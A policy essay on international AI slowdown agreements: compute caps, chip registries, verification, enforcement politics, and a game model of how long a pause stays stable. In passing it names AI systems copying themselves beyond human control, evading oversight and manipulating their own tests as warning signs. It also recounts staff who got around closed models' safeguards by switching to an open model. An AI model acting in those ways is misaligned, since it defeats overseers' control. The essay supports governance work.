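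Aguirre's proposal is closer to a narrow, strictly enforced agreement. It would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of running a model at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten find that it includes a chip registry, licences, approval before training and chips that authorities can switch off, but no measures for finding hidden data centres. A cap as low as MIRI's would fail without such measures, but they matter less at 10²⁷ FLOP because the 100,000 or so chips needed would be difficult to hide. However, the higher cap would allow training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI considers safe.

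Other proposals differ even more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists training thresholds of 10²¹ FLOP from Miotti and Wasil, 10²³ from Bilge, 10²⁴ from Trager and colleagues, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI. A single H100-class chip could reach 10²¹ FLOP in 12 days, so that threshold would cover owners of individual chips. Some of the spread may reflect what each threshold triggers, because a duty to report can start much lower than a ban. Another reason, according to MIRI, is that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. Negotiators would have to choose a number anyway, and each government could find an expert who supported the number it preferred.

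### A pact built around warning signs

Wagman starts from what Washington and Beijing could agree on. She expects them to keep disagreeing about privacy, surveillance, censorship and military AI, so she thinks a framework of broad shared principles would fail. But both would lose if an AI system copied itself beyond human control, built its own successors, evaded oversight or helped someone cause a biological or cyber catastrophe. The warning signs that would trigger the slowdown she proposes therefore concern only these dangers. They could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own tests.

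Wagman wants cheating to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying makes strategic sense, even if verification is imperfect. This is close to the condition in Gan's game. But many of her signs are visible only inside a laboratory, since only the company knows how much of its research is done by AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies. Wagman regards this as part of the answer, but notes that Beijing still would not know whether an American laboratory was continuing in secret, nor would Washington know whether a Chinese one was. An agreement that is narrow in purpose can thus require more intrusive access than broad rules about chips.

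According to Roytburg, Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be easy to agree on because most countries have already renounced those weapons. But it would be a poor first test of verification, since a model small enough to run on a few chips might give useful help in making them, and governments have never agreed on inspections even for biological weapons themselves.

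### Who would enforce a licensing system in China?

*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". Critics who have looked for ways it could fail in China object to this first. Chinese regulators work within a system that the Communist Party directs, and they enforce AI rules in campaigns that follow the Party's priorities. A regulator might overlook a small under-reported training run at a favoured company, and later a large one.

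Local officials want the growth and prestige that a successful AI laboratory brings, so they could delay inspections or filter the information that reaches Beijing. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed after the central government sent its own inspection teams. Companies could also train several smaller models below the licensing threshold, each with its own clean audit, and merge them afterwards.

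The remaining objection is that *A Narrow Path* deals with defection by whole countries only in its second phase, after the moratorium is supposed to be in place. China has more to lose from breaking a treaty while it depends on foreign chips than it will when it can make enough of its own. The critics would address defection earlier, offer benefits such as access to chips and a prominent role in joint projects, and prepare trade penalties. They would also require regulators to be competent and subject to international inspection, rather than independent, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency already works alongside national bodies.

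These objections are more damaging to the broad licensing system than to a chip registry. Licensing a model requires an official to judge whether it is safe, and a company or governor can pressure that official. Counting the chips in a data centre requires much less judgement, and foreign inspectors can do it themselves. Some of the objections also apply to the United States, where a regulator would answer to a president who, Mint reports in *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, has asked AI companies not to slow down.

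### Official resistance and the replies to it

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the day of his summit with Xi he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. After the summit he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He claimed that the United States was at least a year ahead of China and that others wanted to stop American progress for that reason. The November promise of joint guardrails was a change of tone, but Trump has not said that the guardrails would slow development.

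Xi has spoken more warmly about keeping AI under human control, which requires little of him. Chinese resistance centres on the motives behind American proposals. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators argued before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. They expected more American restrictions whatever the talks produced, and thought the restrictions would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

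China is also building its own group. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it as a way to share AI with the developing world. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Withholding chips from outsiders is what makes a compute agreement enforceable, but it would confirm that fear, and it is the method these governments distrust most.

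Each side thus suspects that the other wants limits in order to hold it back. War on the Rocks adds that neither can easily tell civilian from military AI or predict how large an advantage AI will bring, and that great powers have shown little interest in arms control since New START expired. A government in that position has reason to avoid committing itself even if it fears an accident.

MIRI accepts that the political will for its agreement does not exist, but argues that leaders would support it if they understood that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. It also argues against relying on one country to act alone. It estimates that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an American–Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

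Some critics fear that tracking chips and researchers would give governments dangerous powers. MIRI concedes that states could abuse these powers and proposes safeguards such as joint control and narrow legal authority. It considers the alternative worse because a race could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. It also admits that the agreement would give up America's lead, risk exposing secrets and impose costs on industry.

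AI companies also disagree with one another. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again, which weakens the claim that nobody can leave the race. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a greater danger than powerful AI itself. When his staff tried to use closed American models to defend against OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. Extensive testing and licensing would favour the few companies rich enough to comply, so Delangue's objection would apply more to *A Narrow Path* than to a cap that only the largest developers could reach.

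Because political will is lacking, MIRI proposes that governments proceed in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding the chip controls and the training ban later. The September agreement between the United States and China fits the first stage, although neither government has described it as a step towards limits.

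## Can a narrow agreement last, and can it be widened?

The terms of a training pause stay the same while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms. More chips let a secret programme catch up faster, and better algorithms let it do so with fewer chips. An agreement that deterred cheating at first can therefore stop deterring it, even if every member has complied.

### The agreement clock

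Gan calls the effect of growing compute the agreement clock. In the model, the follower advances partly by learning from the leader and partly through its own research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the pace of the follower's own research. A follower that started cheating 24 months into a pause would therefore do its own research four times as fast as one that cheated on the first day. The gap would be the same, because neither state would have advanced in the meantime, but the follower would close it in 5.74 months instead of 12.

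| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter a breakout | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0 to each state, so the pause stops being worthwhile 18.9 months in, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Gan wrote the paper partly to test a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause for five years.

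A government that watched only the gap between the two countries' best models would get no warning, because the gap stays the same throughout. A fixed inspection standard could also mislead it, because inspectors who need ten months to expose a secret programme are quick enough at the start, but a follower that broke out at month 12 would catch up before they found the programme.

The date changes a great deal with the inputs.

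| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both states would support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower makes 59 per cent of its initial progress through its own research, instead of 19 per cent | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never |
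| The two states are equal, and a lead of 12 months' progress is decisive | 12.4 |
| The leader expects 60 per cent of the control in an open race | 2.9 |

An agreement between nearly equal rivals runs out sooner. A follower that learns from the leader slows down as it closes the gap, but one that relies on its own research doesn't. Halving the cost of monitoring would let two states with equal compute begin a pause even if one were six months behind, but by Gan's formula the pause would last only about five months. If the two states start with equal capabilities, a state that cheats takes the lead on the first day it cheats, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead does little harm. If a lead of six months' progress were decisive, a pause between them could never start. China would probably want a deal that let it catch up in chips, and such a deal would also run out sooner.

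Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, which now looks too fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. With a nine-month doubling, and the other inputs refitted to the same starting lag and catch-up time, Gan's equations move the last supportable date from month 18.9 to about month 27. For equal rivals and a decisive lead of 12 months, the date moves from month 12.4 to about month 17.

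Growth may slow further. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. However, the date depends on the cheating party's chips, not the world's. If Washington relaxed its export controls as part of a deal, China's stock could grow much faster than the average. Gan finds that a three-month doubling time would bring the date forward to month 10.9.

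How soon a cheating follower overtakes a paused leader matters less if a state gains only by finishing first. Gan treats the follower as gaining its advantage once it passes the leader. In the same simulation, though, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated from the start would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. The follower's secret lead helps it only if it can use that lead before then, for example in a military crisis.

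In a very dangerous race, states would support a pause for a shorter period, which would start later and end sooner. In Gan's simulation, the leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the states would support the pause only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### Fewer chips for the same ability

Better algorithms also weaken a training cap, because they reduce the compute that a dangerous system needs. Estimates of the rate vary widely. A 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the compute needed for a given performance falls two- to sixfold a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the median at about tenfold, with estimates ranging from 2- to 400-fold, and calls its own method quite unreliable.

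Suppose an ability governments want to prevent takes a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP today. A cluster of 100,000 chips about as fast as an H100 could finish that run in a little under four months. The table shows how soon a much smaller cluster could produce the same ability.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Chips needed after two years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 25,000 | 40 months |
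| 3-fold | 11,000 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2,800 | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 28 | 7 months |

Satellite searches become unreliable for stocks smaller than about 10,000 chips. A government that had hidden 10,000 chips before the agreement began would have too few to break it at first, but enough later, as the number required fell, without buying any more. The falling requirement would also let more states break the agreement, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, so policing declared chips would cost more. If the requirement fell far enough, even secret chip factories would become feasible, because a small project could use cruder chips.

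A cap on training might slow the improvement in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from growth in compute rather than a steady flow of new ideas. Two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer design, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. If the biggest runs stopped growing, such improvements would yield smaller gains, and the low rates in the table would be more plausible than the high ones.

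The evidence for this view is partly extrapolated from smaller experiments, and it covers a period when people did nearly all the research. Barnett points out that models able to automate AI research could speed up algorithmic progress by running, with no large training run for inspectors to find.

### Work outside the rule

Displacement occurs when a restricted activity moves into forms or places that an agreement does not cover. A training pause makes displacement easy because it leaves developers with idle chips. In Gan's baseline, a laboratory uses 50 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, 45 per cent to serve customers and 5 per cent for safety. If a pause freed the research share and the laboratory used it to run existing models, the compute for running models would immediately more than double.

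Hardware is also improving faster at running AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, than at computing in general. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that pace, the laboratory that redirected its idle chips could run almost ten times as much agent work a year after the pause began as it did before.

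Developers could recover some of the ability that training used to provide by letting a model try a problem many times, as Ansari describes. They can also connect the model to tools and a memory of earlier steps, or compress it until it runs on consumer hardware. Ansari also lists ways to build a stronger model without one large run, such as further training a smaller existing model or reusing parts of older ones. Experiments with tools and memory are particularly hard to police because they need little compute and the product is often ordinary software.

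Whether displacement defeats the pause depends mostly on how capable models are when it begins. Barnett would let developers keep running today's models because he thinks they are not dangerous enough to justify the trouble of stopping them. If a pause began after someone had trained a model that could do AI research on its own, the idle chips could run thousands of AI researchers working on better algorithms. The pause would then speed up the decline in the amount of compute needed to violate it.

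Governments might even encourage displacement, since it makes a pause cheap and simple to enforce. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American law, starts with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their compute on running models for others. Chips serving customers can't train a successor, and companies would keep their income. But companies would also run models more, which becomes the most dangerous activity if models can already improve themselves.

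### What governments could not undo

*The Closing Window*, which Barnett published in August 2026, describes fifteen changes that could leave governments unable to stop AI development if they later decide it is too dangerous. Barnett judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Difficulty of reversing it | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods, including heavier use of compute when running models; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing models that can spread and survive without human help |
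| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; chip production spreading to more places; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; AI powers multiplying or going to war |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; a lack of deterrence |

Barnett considers training a dangerous model almost irreversible because nobody knows how to prove that a model no longer exists. The largest published models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a single disk, and ordinary training produces many copies on different machines. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to convince a rival that it had done so. Such a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once it exists, inspectors would have to watch far smaller clusters.

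Nobody knows in advance where these points of no return lie, so Barnett recommends acting early. The measures in *The Closing Window* stop well short of a pause. Governments would find out who holds AI chips, require new chips to report their location, and keep chipmaking equipment in few countries. They would also fund research on monitoring, require AI developers to report their models' abilities, and exchange information such as the sites of large data centres. These measures would help enforce a later agreement, and Barnett expects them to cost relatively little today.

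The classification is one researcher's judgement, with no probabilities attached. Barnett works at MIRI and assumes a strict regime modelled on the institute's draft agreement, so a government that would accept more risk has more time than the paper implies. The ordering still helps in choosing between a broad and a narrow agreement. Although weak enforcement is classed as reversible, leaving it to be fixed later is risky, because chips would spread and algorithms would improve in the meantime, and neither change is easy to undo.

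### Keeping the first deal up to date

Negotiators who expect a cap to become less effective over time could write later reductions into the agreement. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP that fell threefold a year would reach 10²⁶ after 25 months. If the cap fell automatically unless members voted to hold it, no single state could block a reduction, as it could if every reduction needed consensus. The Montreal Protocol's members can tighten its limits without ratifying a new treaty.

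Any schedule for lowering the compute cap would be a guess, since estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2-fold to 60-fold or more a year. If the cap fell too slowly, it would allow dangerous models, and if it fell too quickly, it would forbid harmless ones. Each reduction would make it possible for more countries and smaller sites to break the cap, so a falling cap also needs a chip register from the beginning.

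The agreement clock runs because the stock of chips grows, so a limit on chip production would stop it, but a lower cap would not. If the follower's compute stayed constant, its catch-up time in Gan's model would too, and the states could support the pause for as long as their payoffs and costs did not change. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production. These caps would be expensive because they would hold back every use of AI, not only the dangerous ones. But they would counter the main cause of a narrow agreement's decay, and inspectors would already be in the factories if the agreement tracked new chips.

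Review dates offer a cheaper remedy. A breakout fails if the pause ends, and the leader restarts, before the follower has caught up. In Gan's example, breakouts are too expensive to deter after month 18.9, when catching up takes 6.89 months, so a pause that ended in month 25 would leave a state that cheated after that point too little time to succeed. A 36-month pause would have a gap of about a year, from month 18.9 to month 31.8, in which cheating could succeed. If compute doubled every nine months, the longest pause without a gap would be about 33 months. Members could then renew the pause if inspection had become cheap enough. This arithmetic leaves out the head start that a state cheating near the end would still have in any race that followed, which could tempt it to cheat.

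An end date also carries the risk that slower progress now leads to faster progress later, because laboratories could quickly start much larger training runs once governments let them. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* examines this possibility. After a 36-month pause, compute would have grown 64-fold at Gan's rate and 16-fold at Epoch AI's. The pause is still worthwhile in Gan's model, because three years of safety research reduce the danger of each later step by about 95 per cent. The 95 per cent figure depends on an assumed rate of learning, so a government that thought safety research much less productive would have good reason to fear the restart.

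Matched safety research would help the pause last and make its end safer. Gan finds that each percentage point cut from the chance of catastrophe during a mutual pause keeps both states willing to continue for about two more months. Reducing that chance from 10 to 5 per cent would keep them willing until month 29.2. The research matters more if AI develops slowly. If the step from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top scientists took 36 months instead of 18, matched research would lower the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 10.3 to 1.5 per cent, because most of the danger in that case would come from the follower's weaker safety work.

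Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both countries would benefit from sharing tests and safeguards, and that America's lead in developing them may not last. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that such cooperation carries risks, which governments should weigh before they begin. Negotiators could have each side do its share of the research separately and show inspectors the compute it used, which could reduce the risk of giving away useful technology.

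### Force first or breadth first

Governments could begin with broad principles and add inspections and penalties later, or begin with one enforceable rule and add others. The summit declarations on AI follow the broad approach, and none has led to inspections in the three years since Bletchley. The trade system did move from weak to strong enforcement when its members replaced the GATT's rulings, which a single member could block, with the WTO's. But that took decades, and the members were already gaining from trade in the meantime.

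A training pause cannot wait that long, because the monitoring it needs becomes more expensive the longer the agreement runs. Governments that agreed to pause first and inspect later would go without inspections when they cost least, then pay more for them later.

Downs's 1998 comparison of soft and strict environmental treaties also supports starting with strict rules, but the strict treaties began with few members, not few kinds of obligation. They are therefore more direct evidence for adding states to an enforced agreement than for adding rules to it.

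Adding rules is most practical when the existing inspectors can check them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that governments start with simple inspections, in which inspectors work beside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. Governments could then enforce a range of policies, beginning with limits on AI that improves itself. Barnett's table suggests a second test: the first rules should protect what governments can't recover later. Applying both tests gives an order something like this:

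1. Register chips and monitor the factories that make them, before any limit on training. This needs few inspectors, and lost chips are hard to find again.
2. Put inspectors into declared data centres and agree in advance how members will respond to a breach.
3. Cap training runs, with a schedule for lowering the cap and a date for review.
4. Add matched safety research and rules on running the most capable models, using the same inspectors.
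5. Limit research on algorithms and extend monitoring to small sites, if the cap is wearing out faster than the schedule allows for.

Starting with inspections also uses time well, because methods that reduce the cost of monitoring take years to develop. Every month that inspectors spend learning their job during a pause shortens the response window. However, developers would be free to train more capable models until the third step. If one of those models could do AI research by itself, the fourth step would have to come before the third, and it would be much harder.

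The fifth step is the weak point because inspectors have no reliable way to check research. A broad agreement would ban risky research from the start, but the ban would mostly restrain governments that already intended to comply.

If the compute needed falls threefold each year, 10,000 chips would be enough after 25 months for a violation that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. That is close to the 19 to 27 months that the agreement clock allows for a pause with the inputs above. Negotiators who start with a narrow pause may therefore have about two years to widen it.

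### The case against starting narrow

A narrow agreement could make people feel safer than they are. Suppose it sets a fixed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training runs, and the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls tenfold a year. Two years later, inspectors might correctly announce that nobody had exceeded the cap, even though a permitted run of 10²⁵ FLOP had produced the ability it was meant to prevent. Ministers who had won credit for the agreement would have little reason to point this out, and public pressure for stronger limits could fade.

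Members could respond by testing the best models trained below the cap and publishing the results alongside the inspectors' findings. A sharp rise in ability would show that the cap was too high, even if every member had complied with it. The tests are not yet reliable enough to trigger a change in the cap automatically. Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that nobody can translate their results into a level of risk. A broad declaration does not avoid this problem, because governments can also take credit for signing a statement that nobody enforces.

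A pause between two powers would also leave other states with rules they had no part in writing. They might tolerate this while only the two powers could train dangerous models, but as the compute needed fell, more states could train them. Barnett observes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. If these states joined only after building large clusters, they could demand major concessions.

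A narrow agreement can still have many members. A chip register would be little work for a country with few chips, so many governments could join it from the start, while the two leading powers alone negotiated the cap. Barnett suggests offering small buyers remote access to chips in large data centres instead of selling them the hardware. That would keep the chips easy to track, but it would deepen the dependence on foreign suppliers that countries such as Pakistan already resent. Those countries would find it easier to accept guaranteed access, which suppliers could suspend only for a proven breach, than a promise of goodwill.

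A narrow first agreement could also end up being the only one. Once a rule exempts running models, companies will invest in that business, customers will come to depend on it, and both will oppose any later limit. Barnett expects AI companies to grow more powerful and to lobby against restraint. Unlike chemical companies when the Montreal Protocol was widened, they have no substitute to sell.

Negotiators would therefore do best to settle how an agreement will grow before those interests form. They could give exemptions an expiry date but let the core rules continue, so that the limits would not all lapse on the same day, as New START's did. An exemption for running the most capable models might end after two years unless members renewed it, while the cap and the inspections stayed in force. Some governments would refuse to sign on those terms, because they could not yet estimate how much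 the limit would hurt them. A shorter exemption for the few models able to do AI research, and a longer one for all other models, would reduce that uncertainty and put the earliest deadline on the activity that could undermine the cap fastest.
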